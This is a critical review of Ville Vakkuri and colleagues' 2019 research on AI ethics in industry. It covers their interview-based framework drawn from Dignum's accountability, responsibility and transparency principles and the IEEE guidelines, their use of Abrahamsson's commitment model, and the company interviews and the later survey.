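# Ville Vakkuri's 2019 case studies and research framework on AI ethics in industry

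## Why the researchers went to developers

AI ethics guidelines set out principles, such as transparency or fairness, for AI systems and the people who make them. Governments, companies and professional bodies published dozens of them in the late 2010s. In 2019 Ville Vakkuri, Kai-Kristian Kemell, Pekka Abrahamsson and colleagues at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland published several papers on what became of those principles in industry. They interviewed 14 people who develop AI systems or run the projects, six in one study and eight in another, and built a framework for planning such interviews and sorting the answers. Their main claim was that the guidelines had hardly reached the people doing the work. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues wrote in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) that the academic discussion "has not permeated the industry at large".

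The group came from information systems science, which studies how organisations build and use software, rather than from philosophy. Vakkuri was working toward a doctorate on turning ethical principles into development practices. Vakkuri's dissertation collects five articles, from a 2018 paper with Abrahamsson on the key concepts of AI ethics to one on ECCOLA, a method for working ethical questions into software development. Abrahamsson, the senior member, had published a model in 2002 of commitment among people trying to improve how their organisation makes software, and the group used it to analyse the interviews. Kemell is second author on every paper in the series.

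### Many principles, little knowledge of practice

By mid-2019, many organisations had published principles for AI ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) counted at least 84 initiatives with published statements. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019), using other lists, counted more than 70 documents in three years. France, Germany and Finland had national reports that stressed ethics, and Google, Microsoft and Intel had published principles or recommendations. A European Commission expert group presented guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. On 22 May, the 36 members of the OECD and six other countries agreed on a common set of principles, and three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released another 15. The contents of these documents overlapped considerably. According to Morley and colleagues' summary,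 a review of 84 documents by Jobin and colleagues found no principle common to all of them, but transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half.

Ethically Aligned Design, from the engineering association IEEE, is the most important document for the Jyväskylä work. IEEE had launched a Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems to make designers of such systems more aware of ethical issues, and in 2019 the initiative published the first edition of these guidelines. They contain numbered principles, including transparency and accountability but, on the Jyväskylä group's reading, not fairness. Some of the advice is fairly specific. For example, the initiative treats documentation as key to transparency and encourages developers to give users technical details of a system. IEEE also ran working groups under the same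 brand on a series of standards called P7000, and it promoted the teaching of ethics in university computing courses.

Vakkuri and colleagues point out that the initiative had not produced a specific tool or method that developers could use at work. IEEE's contributors acknowledged in the 2019 edition that much remained to be done between research and practice, but they gave no data on the size of the gap. Mittelstadt complains that most guidelines avoid technical definitions, with Ethically Aligned Design as an exception, but adds that its uptake in companies "remains to be seen".

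Morley and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Miller and Coldicott in which 79 percent of tech workers said they would like practical resources to help with ethical questions. This is some evidence of demand, but it doesn't show what the workers were doing in the meantime.

The group started with developers because people affected by an AI system can't always opt out of it. Someone who dislikes an ordinary piece of software can stop using it, but a job applicant whose application an AI system filters is not a user and has no say in the matter, so any protection has to come from the people who build or buy the system. One of the group's examples is Amazon's recruitment tool, which was heavily biased against women because the company trained it on past hires, who were mostly men. Company policy can direct development work, but in the group's view many small decisions still fall to individuals.

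Mittelstadt, by contrast, argues that developers work within limits set by their employers, and that focusing on the ethics of individuals draws attention away from organisations and business models. Vakkuri and colleagues partly accept this. They write that nobody can expect developers to carry out a comprehensive ethical analysis without help or training, and they suggest dividing up the work or hiring specialists. Mittelstadt's objection is a reason not to leave ethics to developers, but researchers still have reason to interview them, because they are well placed to describe any limits their employers set.

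### The experiment on the ACM code

The group doubts guidelines largely because of one experiment. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body that had just revised it for the first time since 1992.

The researchers learned little from pilot interviews about people's own ethical decisions, so they turned to a question-and-answer site for programmers. They sorted 82 posts about ethical problems into six clusters and wrote short scenarios based on them. They added scenarios from an older study of corporate codes, then ran a pilot and kept 11. One resembled the Volkswagen affair, in which software lowered a car's emissions whenever it detected an inspection, and another resembled the case of an engineer who took self-driving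 code home from Waymo. The participants were 63 students on a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

Every participant read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. They were then randomly assigned to one of two groups. The 78 people in the first group read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version of the code with the option to open it in full. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Participants then went through the scenarios in random order and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

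The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 scenarios. On the Waymo scenario, 27 of the 29 students with the code said they would stay late at the office rather than copy the work to a personal drive, as did 32 of the 34 without it.

It is unclear how much this shows. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions rather than behaviour, that two options per scenario are too few, and that a larger sample might reveal a difference. The counts support the last point. On a second scenario about intellectual property, 35 of 49 professionals with the code (71 percent) picked the first option, against 28 of 56 without it (50 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The control group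 had also read a sentence about strong ethical standards, so the study compared a code with a general reminder rather than with nothing.

Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories, and none of them said they would build the test-evading software. Students who did not mention it were more willing to build it (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues took this as a hint that well-known scandals may influence developers even if codes of ethics do not.

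The Jyväskylä researchers overstate what the experiment showed. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) says it showed that developers "had not changed their ways of working at all", but the experiment did not observe how anyone worked. The researchers extend the result to AI guidelines by analogy, with varying confidence. In that paper it is "possible" that AI guidelines have had as little effect, while in the paper on the framework they are "unlikely" to see large-scale adoption.

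Better evidence was available in a meta-analysis of professional behaviour in general, which Mittelstadt cites. It found that the mere existence of a code has no discernible effect on unethical conduct, and that an effect appears only when an organisation builds the code into its culture and enforces it. Experiments outside software are more mixed than the ACM result alone would suggest. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect. Together, these findings make it reasonable to expect little from a voluntary guideline that no employer enforces, though they don't show that guidelines are useless.

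In 2019, Mittelstadt argued that AI principles might stall because AI development, unlike medicine, has no proven methods for turning principles into practice, and no shared professional duties or strong sanctions to make up for this. Morley and colleagues argued the same year that the field had concentrated on the "what" of ethics and neglected the "how", and that most of the tools they found came with little guidance for developers on how to use them.

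### What interviews can and cannot show

Mittelstadt also called for case studies of working AI systems, especially in companies closed to outside scrutiny. The Jyväskylä group did a multiple case study, which looks closely at several instances of the same kind of thing, here companies or projects, and compares them. This method is useful when researchers know too little about a subject to design a survey. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer worked from a prepared list of questions but could follow up on answers. The interviews therefore covered common ground, while people could still raise things the list left out.

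In the five-company study, the interviewers mostly avoided the word "ethics" because people understand it in different ways. They asked practical questions instead, such as how well a team documents its work and whether anyone can trace a decision back to the person who made it. But they also asked directly whether ethics was useful to the organisation and whether its development practices took ethics into account.

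Interviews like these can bring out the reasons developers give for doing or neglecting something, and one clear example is enough to show that a practice exists somewhere. But they cannot show how common anything is. None of the five companies had a method for dealing with ethics. Even if they had been a random sample of AI companies, which nobody claims, that result would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with as many as 45 percent of companies having one. Adding the three healthcare projects, which also had no such method, lowers that limit to about 31 percent. At four of the five companies, including a consultancy with more than 100,000 staff, the researchers interviewed only one employee.

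McNamara and colleagues first tried interviewing software engineering researchers, but concluded that people might not remember their own ethical decisions or be comfortable discussing them face to face, so they switched to a questionnaire. The Jyväskylä group asked about practices rather than personal dilemmas, which probably made the conversation easier, but they still relied on what people said about their work rather than a record of it.

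Interviews also cannot establish why something is missing. When developers report that they use no ethics tools, the tools may not exist, or they may exist but never have reached the company. The five-company study favors the first explanation and calls for new tools and methods. Morley and colleagues read the same interviews and thought the second more likely. They reviewed 425 sources and found many tools, though most were immature or hard to use, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

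### Which paper reports which interviews

In *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson date the framework to late 2017, about a year before the ACM experiment appeared and well before the two critiques of principles. Those works support the project but did not prompt it.

The same interviews appear under several titles, so the publications are easy to miscount. The five-company study came out as a preprint in June 2019, and its final version is the journal article *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* by Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2022). The healthcare study also began as a June 2019 preprint. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) published the peer-reviewed version under the same main title, as an eight-page paper for PROFES, a conference on software process improvement. The group then summarised the healthcare interviews in the framework paper and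 wrote them up again at greater length for XP 2020, a conference on agile software development.

| Publication | Date | Interviews behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Five-company study, Vakkuri and colleagues | Preprint June 2019, journal version 2022 | Six, in five companies |
| Healthcare study, long preprint, Vakkuri and colleagues | June 2019 | Eight, in three projects |
| Healthcare study, PROFES paper, Vakkuri and colleagues | November 2019 | The same eight |
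| Framework paper, Vakkuri and colleagues | 2019 | The same eight, in summary |
| Healthcare study, XP 2020 version | 2020 | The same eight |

The evidence therefore consists of 14 interviews in two sets, rather than four or five independent studies. Agreement between the five-company study and the healthcare study adds some support because they report on different people, but agreement among the healthcare papers adds none because they share the same interviews. The group drew eleven numbered conclusions from the eight interviews in the long preprint, four in the framework paper and nine in the 2020 version.

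Jantunen's (2020) master's thesis from the same university, *Practical Implications of Ethics in AI Development*, presents a multiple case study of people developing AI prototypes. Abrahamsson supervised the thesis, and Jantunen co-authored the XP 2020 version. Given that overlap, the thesis can't safely be counted as a third set of interviews.

The two studies' labels are also easy to confuse, because both number their interviewees from R1 and letter their cases from A. R1 is a data scientist or engineer at a large software company in one study and a data analyst on a healthcare project in the other.

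## The research framework and how it measures commitment

The interviewers wanted to learn about ethics while mostly avoiding the word, so they asked about topics from their framework. It contains three broad principles from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and 13 narrower items that the group drew from IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design guidelines. They interpreted the answers using Abrahamsson's model of commitment.

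### Dignum's principles and what the group changed

In 2017 Dignum proposed that AI systems should rest on accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reports that she defined accountability as the need to explain and justify decisions and actions to users, partners and others who deal with the system. Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms by which a system makes decisions and learns, and it also covers the data. Responsibility is a chain that links a system's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else whose actions contributed to it. Delft Design for Values (2018) restates the principles and explains that they are needed because systems increasingly decide and act without direct human control, and greater autonomy calls for greater responsibility.

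Parts of this describe a machine rather than the people who build it. Dignum wanted the account of a decision to follow from the system's own algorithms and data, including some representation of the moral values and social norms of the setting. The Jyväskylä group was studying development work, and a distinction that Dignum drew in 2018 gave them a way to set the machine's own ethics aside:

- Ethics by design means building ethical reasoning into a system's behaviour, as in a robot that weighs moral considerations before it acts.
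- Ethics in design means the regulatory and engineering methods that people use to analyse and evaluate a system's ethical implications.
- Ethics for design means the codes of conduct, standards and certification that protect the integrity of developers and users.

Vakkuri and colleagues limited their framework to ethics in design and ethics for design. It therefore covers how the developers of a self-driving car record and review their decisions, but not the car's own ability to choose between two collisions on moral grounds.

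They also distinguish two kinds of transparency. Transparency of the system means understanding how it works and why it did what it did, while transparency of development means knowing what the team decided, who decided it and why. A team can easily have one without the other. It might keep excellent records of a project built around a purchased neural network that nobody on the team understands, or write a simple, readable algorithm without recording why it chose that algorithm.

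The group changed the definition of responsibility more. They called Dignum's chain the least accurately defined part of ART and judged it not "actionable". They replaced it with an idea from the IEEE guidelines, that responsibility is an attitude or a felt moral obligation to act ethically. Accountability then covers outside pressure, such as the law, while responsibility covers internal motivation. As a simplified test, they suggest that developers ask themselves whether they would be fine with using their own system.

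This departure is probably smaller than it sounds. *Designing for Accountable Agents* summarises Dignum's view of responsibility as developers and organisations taking responsibility for their systems at every stage of development, which is fairly close to what the Jyväskylä group wanted. The chain also reappears in the detailed items, two of which cover whom developers hold responsible for harm and whose job it is to fix problems. But the new definition does shift attention from a network of owners, manufacturers and users to the conscience of one developer, the kind of shift Mittelstadt warned about.

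### The 13 items

Each principle in the framework has four or five items. Vakkuri's group matched all but one of these items to at least one of the eight general principles in the 2019 edition of Ethically Aligned Design.

| Item | Plain meaning | IEEE principles cited |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | | |
| 1.1 Feature traceability | The team can trace what the system does to the part that causes it | Transparency (5) |
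| 1.2 Predictability | The system behaves as its developers expect | Transparency (5), accountability (6) |
| 1.3 Traceable decisions | The team can trace a decision to the developer who made it | Human rights (1), transparency (5), accountability (6) |
| 1.4 Decision-making strategies | The project has a clear way of making decisions | Transparency (5), accountability (6) |
| **Accountability** | | |
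| 2.1 Preparing for the unexpected | The team takes steps to prevent or control surprises | Competence (8) |
| 2.2 Preparing for misuse and error | The team takes steps to prevent or control misuse and error scenarios | Awareness of misuse (7), competence (8) |
| 2.3 Error handling | The team has practices for dealing with software errors | Effectiveness (4), awareness of misuse (7) |
| 2.4 Data security | The team protects the system from attack and handles data securely | Data agency (3) |
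| **Responsibility** | | |
| 3.1 Perception of responsibility | Developers feel responsible and have some idea of what that involves | Well-being (2), effectiveness (4), accountability (6) |
| 3.2 Distribution of responsibility | Whom developers hold responsible, for example for harm | Accountability (6) |
| 3.3 Encountered problems | How the team tackles errors, and whose job that is | Awareness of misuse (7), competence (8) |
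| 3.4 Feelings of concern | Developers worry about issues related to their software | None |
| 3.5 Data sensitivity | Developers' attitude to data privacy and security | Well-being (2), data agency (3) |

The items match the principles only loosely. The group cites IEEE's accountability principle for three transparency items and two responsibility items, but for none of the four accountability items. Those four are mostly about keeping a system from failing. Dignum used "accountability" to mean explaining decisions, but a team could satisfy all four items without explaining a decision to anyone.

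Some items also overlap. Data security (2.4) and data sensitivity (3.5) differ mainly in that the first is about what the team does and the second is about how developers feel. Error handling (2.3) and encountered problems (3.3) overlap in a similar way. The group calls all 13 items "actions", but a feeling of concern isn't an action, and the later analysis depends on telling concerns and actions apart.

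### Why transparency comes first

The framework's diagram has items beneath the principles and lines between them. One line runs from transparency to accountability and responsibility, because the group treats transparency as a condition for both. They take this idea from a 2009 paper by the philosophers Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi, who call transparency "pro-ethical" because it makes acting on moral principles possible, though it may not be a moral good in itself.

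If a diagnostic tool gives a patient a wrong result, investigators first have to find out what in the system produced it, which requires transparency of the system. They then have to find out who chose that component or training data, and why, which requires transparency of development. They need both kinds of transparency before they can ask the right person to justify the choice.

The argument works well for accountability after something has gone wrong. It is weaker for responsibility as the group defines it, because a developer can feel a strong duty to patients while working with a model that nobody can inspect. The group answers that people must understand what their actions mean in order to act responsibly. That seems right, but it means developers need transparency to act well on a sense of duty, not to have one.

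Transparency is not enough on its own either. Vakkuri and colleagues cite Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, for the point that seeing the code does little good if people don't understand the algorithm or the system as a whole.

### Commitment nets

The principles and items give interviewers topics to raise, but no way to judge whether a developer who calls privacy important means it. To judge that, the group turned to research on software process improvement, the effort to change how an organisation makes software.

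Studies had found that nearly two-thirds of such efforts failed or fell short, and people in the field widely agreed that commitment was essential to success. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Commitment Nets in Software Process Improvement*, argued that existing models wrongly treated commitment as something that develops in fixed steps and that managers can control. His alternative has six elements:

- Actors are individuals, groups or whole organisations.
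- Drivers are the influences on an actor. Some are internal, such as personal interest or a project's costs and benefits, and others are external, such as the market or the profession.
- Concerns are the continuing needs or worries that an actor wants to address.
- Actions are what the actor does about them.
- Commitment is the actor's attachment to a goal, which an observer infers from a concern and a matching action.
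- Outcomes are the results, intended or not, and they influence later drivers, concerns and actions.

Managers at one company Abrahamsson studied, a maker of electronic ticketing systems, worried about usability problems and the company's image, so they joined a university project on usability. The project team interviewed 20 people to assess current practice. They got the report they wanted, but the academic vocabulary put staff off the idea. The model has separate nets for the organisation, its groups and its individual members, so Abrahamsson could follow how one group's action changed another group's commitment.

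The Jyväskylä group relies most on one rule from this model: "A concern without corresponding action cannot be regarded as commitment." Abrahamsson's example is a person who professes commitment to preserving nature but never recycles, attends a meeting or hands out a leaflet. Vakkuri and colleagues give the example of someone who worries about their weight but is not committed to losing it, because they change neither their diet nor their exercise.

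Action alone doesn't show that someone is committed either. A person handing out environmental leaflets in the rain may care about nature or just need the money, so Abrahamsson treats action as a sign of potential commitment until the observer knows the concern behind it. He also holds that commitment varies in degree.

The group focused on concerns and actions. The tables in the five-company study also list drivers, such as customer need or legislation, but neither study traces how commitment moves between a developer, a team and a company.

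The 2019 case studies also had much less evidence than Abrahamsson's research. He had more than 1,000 pages of transcripts from over 30 interviews, along with diaries, emails and company documents, and he followed improvement projects for 12 and 14 months. The 2019 interviews covered each project at only one point in time, so nobody could check whether a concern later led to action.

The group was more interested in finding practices than in judging anyone's commitment, and the two aims can lead to different conclusions about the same work. If a team documents its code because a customer demands it, the group counts the documentation as a practice that supports transparency. By Abrahamsson's rule, the same documentation would show commitment to the customer and perhaps none to ethics.

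Even if the evidence clearly showed that a team was committed to ethics, the team might still build a harmful system. Abrahamsson notes that decades of research on employees had found no direct relationship between commitment and performance.

### One remark, worked through

A developer on one of the healthcare projects, a diagnostics tool that uses speech recognition, told the interviewers that data safety "hasn't really been a main focus." The developer said there were probably many things the team would have to take into account eventually.

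The analysts first gave every quote in each transcript a code describing its content. Next they listed each person's concerns together with any related actions, and compared the lists across people and projects. Finally they compared the results with the framework.

The remark relates to at least three items. One is data security (2.4), because the developer reports little or no protective work. Another is data sensitivity (3.5), because the developer accepts that the subject matters but treats it as something that can wait. The remark also expresses mild concern (3.4). The published papers don't include the coded transcripts, so this coding is an illustration, and the group may have coded the remark differently.

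The developer is concerned about data security but has taken no matching action, which counts as a lack of commitment under the group's rule.

That is a lot to conclude from one remark. The developer said "yet", which suggests the work might come later. The group could record such plans in the five-company study, where some table entries read "planned future action", but a plan still doesn't count as an action under the rule. A developer may also not know what the rest of the company does about security.

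The healthcare papers treat the remark differently. The long preprint reports that developers treated cybersecurity as part of standard company protocol, then prints the remark, which seems to contradict this. The PROFES version leaves the remark out. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *This is Just a Prototype*, restore it and add that in some cases the teams had not yet taken the measures needed to comply with the law. This last version fits the interviews best.

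### Problems with the design

The framework's most obvious gap is fairness. In the five-company study, the group defines fairness as treating all users, and everyone whose data a system handles, equally. They call it relevant but exclude it because it is not among IEEE's principles, without arguing for or against its importance. In the PROFES paper, they admit that the framework may miss parts of the AI ethics debate, such as fairness, but defend the IEEE guidelines as a distillation of the debate's most important parts.

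In the framework paper, Vakkuri and his colleagues explain that they built the framework in late 2017, when fairness was still an emerging topic, and that it had since become central. They recommend adding fairness, and perhaps trustworthiness as well. They had earlier left trustworthiness out because it is a feeling in the user, which developers cannot build into a system directly.

No item deals directly with whether a system treats some people worse than others, as Amazon's recruitment tool did. A team could have traceable features, secure data and careful error handling without ever having checked its results for women and men separately. An interviewee could bring up bias unprompted, but if nobody did, that would be little evidence of whether developers cared.

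Translation also makes the answers harder to interpret. The group held the healthcare interviews in Finnish so that people wouldn't cut their answers short out of discomfort with English. In the 2020 paper they acknowledge that accountability and responsibility may not translate straightforwardly. The Finnish word *vastuu* can mean responsibility or liability, so a question about *vastuu* could prompt an answer about conscience or one about the law. The interviewers tried to clear up misunderstandings, which will have helped, but a reader of the translated quotes can't tell which sense a speaker had in mind.

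The distinction between responsibility and accountability is unclear in English too. *AI and Ethics* (2021) observes that people rarely discuss it, and defines responsibility as a duty to complete a task, which is neither Dignum's chain nor an inner sense of obligation. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a literature review, found that few of the studies it covered cited responsibility as a principle, and suggests that researchers may see it as part of accountability. The Jyväskylä group's five-company study reports the two under one heading and labels five of its conclusions with both. Findings about the two together are therefore more reliable than any claim that developers had one but lacked the other.

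The most serious problem is inferring a lack of commitment from a lack of action, since people also fail to act because they lack time, money, skill or authority. The weight-loss example is misleading here because most people have some control over what they eat, whereas a junior developer may have none over a project's budget. The developer who made the remark about data safety was a junior on a project with scarce resources and notable time pressure. According to the 2020 paper, managers on that project put no resources into making the algorithms transparent because it was not a formal requirement.

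Later research suggests that such limits are common. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give ethics work lower priority than other AI development. Startups had more trouble than large technology companies. In one study, people in small firms recognised the value of checking their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left them little time or money to do it. Deng and colleagues also report that shortages of time and staff discourage people from taking up ethics work at all, so a lack of support may itself weaken commitment.

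The Jyväskylä group recognized part of this problem. They write in the framework paper that concerns are worth studying partly because they may reveal developers who wanted to act ethically but couldn't. They also conclude from the healthcare interviews that developers lacked the means to address their concerns. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim that inaction points to a lack of commitment, because someone without the means to act may be as committed as anyone.

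Abrahamsson's full model could have eased the problem. An analyst using all three levels could record a concern in the developer's personal net and the missing support in the organisation's net, and would then have grounds to say where commitment was absent. With only concerns and actions to go on, it is safer to read a concern without action as a sign that something is blocking the work, and to ask further questions to find out what.

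In the framework paper, the group already planned to turn the framework into a set of practical cards using Essence, a language for describing software engineering methods. This work led to the ECCOLA method. In *ECCOLA*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2021) describe 21 cards in eight themes, which now include fairness but no separate theme for responsibility. They kept the cards but dropped Essence because it made the method too heavy.

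## Interviews in five companies and the survey that followed

The five companies all developed AI but otherwise had little in common. Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed two data scientists at a general software company with more than 400 employees, and one person at each of the others. At the two small firms, each with fewer than 25 employees, they interviewed the development lead of a healthcare software business and the chief technology officer (CTO) of a firm whose systems advise workers in places such as paper plants. At the two multinationals, they interviewed a functional designer in a consultancy and the lead of AI development at a vehicle company with more than 25,000 employees. Every company was either Finnish or took part only through its Finnish branch.

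### Useful, but not part of the work

When asked, all six interviewees said that taking ethics into account was useful to their organisation, but that its AI development practices did not do so.

The second answer supports the study's key finding, that none of the companies used a tool or method for AI ethics. But it is hard to interpret because it came from one of the few questions that used the word "ethics". The CTO avoided that word at work, calling it "the kind of word that everyone understands in their own way".

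The medical development lead, for example, answered no but explained that strict regulation and in-house quality measures already covered these matters. Other respondents described documentation, audits, pilot runs and model validation. So the "no" probably means that nobody thought of this work as ethics or had a method by that name, not that the companies did nothing. Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledge that the industry takes some ethical values into account in an ad hoc way.

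The interviews do support the claim that the academic debate felt remote. The medical development lead, whose product informs doctors' decisions, thought the debate hardly affected most companies, "excluding maybe Google and some others like that", because AI was not yet advanced enough to need deep ethical consideration.

### Concerns and actions

Besides transparency, accountability and responsibility, the interviews covered predictability, meaning that a system does what people expect in a given situation. The group's example is an autonomous coffee machine that works eight times out of ten and leaves its owner wondering what happened the other two times. The group treats predictability as part of transparency, since developers who understand a system can more easily prevent or fix surprises. However, a sealed device may behave predictably for years without anyone knowing how it works.

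The analysts then listed each person's concerns next to any matching actions, following Abrahamsson's rule that a concern without action is not commitment. The table below summarizes three of the eight lists.

| Respondent | So that developers understand the system | If the system makes a mistake in use | To limit potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist or engineer, software | No action | Accept the small odds, react, apologise | Keep to contracts, manage the project responsibly |
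| Senior data scientist, software | Not listed | React, apologise; action plan still to come | No action |
| Development lead, healthcare | Study the training data | Gather feedback, use mistakes as training examples | Accept the small odds, talk to the customer |
| CTO, process industry | Study the AI used as a template, build in analytics | Pilot before release, fix issues, narrow the functions | Not listed |
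| Functional designer, consulting | No action yet; documentation planned | Oversee pilots, cut functions, fix bugs | Design the system so that wrong decisions do no harm |
| AI development lead, vehicles | Study the training and test data, verify the model | Backup systems | Minimise harm, aim to cause less than humans do |

All five companies wanted their developers to understand the system, but the analysts identified steps towards this at only the healthcare, process-industry and vehicle companies. Even at the vehicle company, the AI lead said the neural network's complexity made it difficult to explain directly why it had made a particular decision.

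The companies had done slightly more for users. At four of the five, all but the healthcare company, someone had tried to help users understand the system, usually by educating the customer or writing a description of it.

Documentation was the most common way to track who decided what during development. Respondents at the software, healthcare and consulting companies mentioned it, and the first two companies also conducted audits. The vehicle company had launched a new management process instead, and the list of these practices doesn't include the CTO. Vakkuri and colleagues later write that all the companies acknowledged the importance of documentation, which goes further than their list. They also concede that they don't know whether any company's documentation was good enough. Companies usually kept documentation because of customers and project needs rather than ethics.

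Everyone worried about unpredictable behaviour, and on this issue some took substantial action. The healthcare team had removed functions and narrowed its use of machine learning, and its lead said the team had so far explained every faulty result. The consultancy used its system only in confined spaces. But the two data scientists at the software company planned to react and apologise if something went wrong. The group calls this "a very ad hoc plan" and takes it as a sign of weak commitment. That may be fair, but the stakes differ between companies, since an apology may be enough for a faulty business report but is plainly not enough for a faulty vehicle.

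Some of the listed actions, such as "awareness of unpredictability" and accepting a small chance of error, are states of mind. Counting them as actions makes it easier to mistake a concern for a commitment. A stricter count would leave more gaps than the published lists show.

The group interviewed two people only at the software company, and their answers differed noticeably. Only one of them educated customers about the system, and only one could name steps against potential harm. They may have worked on different projects, but the contrast suggests that a single interview can easily miss what a company does, and the group had just one interview from each of the other four companies.

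### Harm and who answers for it

Five of the six respondents were concerned that their systems could cause harm. They mostly thought of injury, and some saw no direct potential for harm in a purely digital product such as a business intelligence system. Vakkuri and colleagues contrast this focus on injury with systemic effects. For example, drivers may behave more cautiously or erratically around autonomous vehicles, which may confuse the vehicles' software.

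The preprint's conclusion about harm changed between the results section and the summary table. The group split it in two, so the results section has nine numbered conclusions and the table has ten, and the later ones are numbered differently. The wording also became stronger. In the results, developers "often" ignore potential systemic effects, but in the table they ignore systemic, social and emotional effects, with no "often". The interviews give little support for the stronger version. The group had left fairness out of the study, so a developer who never mentioned bias may not have been asked a question that called for it.

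Another conclusion is that the potential for physical harm gives developers personal reasons to act responsibly. The support for this is thin, since only one of three cases fits. The medical development lead felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. But the vehicle company's AI lead, whose product could obviously injure people, has "no clear driver" in the list on harm, and the senior data scientist at the general software company is listed there with a personal driver but no action.

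Respondents felt that users, whether doctors or factory workers, had to judge the system's suggestions for themselves once the respondents had taken what precautions they could. They also thought that users lacked the technical knowledge to benefit from seeing how the system worked. The CTO said that paper plant workers neither knew nor needed to know what happened inside the system, only that data went in and suggestions came out. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that, together, these two views leave users to evaluate a system they don't understand.

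The two views aren't strictly incompatible. A doctor can check a suggested diagnosis against a patient's symptoms without following the algorithm, but needs to know when the system tends to be wrong. The functional designer wondered how to tell users about uncertainty in the data, but hadn't really spoken to any end users. The group says that developers' low opinion of users' technical knowledge contradicts the literature on transparency. The interviews show that developers disagree with the literature, but not that they are right about users, whom nobody interviewed.

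### Does regulation raise awareness?

The second numbered conclusion is that regulations make developers deal with ethical issues and become more aware of them. The evidence given is a quotation from the medical development lead, who said that these things came as a given because the regulatory requirements were very strict. The lead added that "we consequently think about these things [ethics] even less", because the rules were already so clear.

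The quotation supports the first half of the conclusion and contradicts the second. The lists of concerns and actions are consistent with this. The healthcare company's reasons for studying its training data, keeping an audit trail and following a security policy include regulation or legislation, and the vehicle company's reasons for having backup systems include legislation. So there is some evidence that rules change what teams do, but nothing in the published interviews shows that rules make developers more aware of ethics.

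Vakkuri and colleagues say that the same lead had a more practical view of ethics than the other respondents, which could be used to defend the conclusion. But the lead's view was that someone outside the team had already done the ethical thinking. That can work well where the rules are good, but where they have gaps, a team that relies on them may have nobody looking for the problems they leave out. The group recommends legislation as one way to bring ethics into practice, which still makes sense if the aim is to get developers to adopt particular practices rather than to make them more reflective.

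### A survey of 211 companies

The group followed the interviews with a much larger survey. *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 249 people in 211 software companies, 106 of which developed AI. The companies included 111 from Finland and 53 from the United States, with the rest from 18 other countries. The questions covered the same four topics as the interviews.

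Respondents were often unsure about liability, with 39 percent skipping the question or saying they didn't know. Of those who answered a question on personal responsibility, 49 percent felt responsible for any harm their software caused. That is about 41 percent of all respondents, since 16 percent skipped the question.

Of the organisations surveyed, 48 percent had a fallback plan for irregularities, and 51 percent thought their system could not be misused at all. That belief seems doubtful, since most software can be misused. Most respondents called their systems predictable, although 34 percent of the companies had run into problems because a system did something unexpected.

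On documentation, 43 percent of those who answered thought it enough to meet the mandatory regulatory standard, and 26 percent reported scarce documentation or none. This makes documentation look less well established than it did in the interviews. The survey also gives weaker support for the idea that developers hand final responsibility to users. The interview study had presented this attitude as general, but 36 percent of those who answered the survey thought that meeting mandatory standards was sufficient and that staying safe was then up to the user. The answers about minimum standards also fit the medical development lead's remark, since many people evidently think that meeting the legal requirement is enough.

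The survey was originally meant to test how much better AI companies understood AI ethics than other software companies. Vakkuri and colleagues found no notable difference and concluded that companies treat AI as just another feature where ethics is concerned. The similarity may also be due to the questions, many of which, such as those on liability, misuse and documentation, apply to any software. A company could check its training data for bias and still give the same answers as other software companies. The article also combines the two groups in its figures and reports no statistical test of the difference.

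The comparison between countries matters more for the five-company study, because Vakkuri and his co-authors had worried that American companies might be more aware of the academic debate. The survey again showed no notable difference, except that the Finnish companies worked in more regulated industries and put more emphasis on industry rules. This is mildly reassuring but not conclusive, because even if the samples of 111 and 53 companies were random, chance could hide or produce a gap of roughly 16 percentage points on an evenly split question.

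The samples were also not random. The group bought the American answers through SurveyMonkey Audience, which sells access to respondents, but collected most of the survey's answers face to face. People may describe their employer differently to an interviewer than on an online form, so the difference in method could have hidden a real difference between the countries.

Self-reporting probably makes the results look too good. About 43 percent of companies said they could trace decisions back to individuals, but the researchers doubted many of these claims because the companies' written answers generally described weaker practices than their ratings implied.

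The group also inferred that AI ethics guidelines had made no notable difference to practice. The results are consistent with guidelines having had little influence, but they don't measure that influence, because none of the published questions covered whether anyone had read or used a guideline, and there is no earlier survey to compare with.

### Newer figures on teams and companies

Developers now describe their work very differently. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, published in August 2025, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Of these, 307 had experience developing AI. Among those with AI experience, 23.9 percent said they always considered AI ethics principles in their work, 44.5 percent said they often did, and 2 percent said they never did. 89 percent were at least somewhat familiar with the principle of transparency,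 and 88 percent with accountability.

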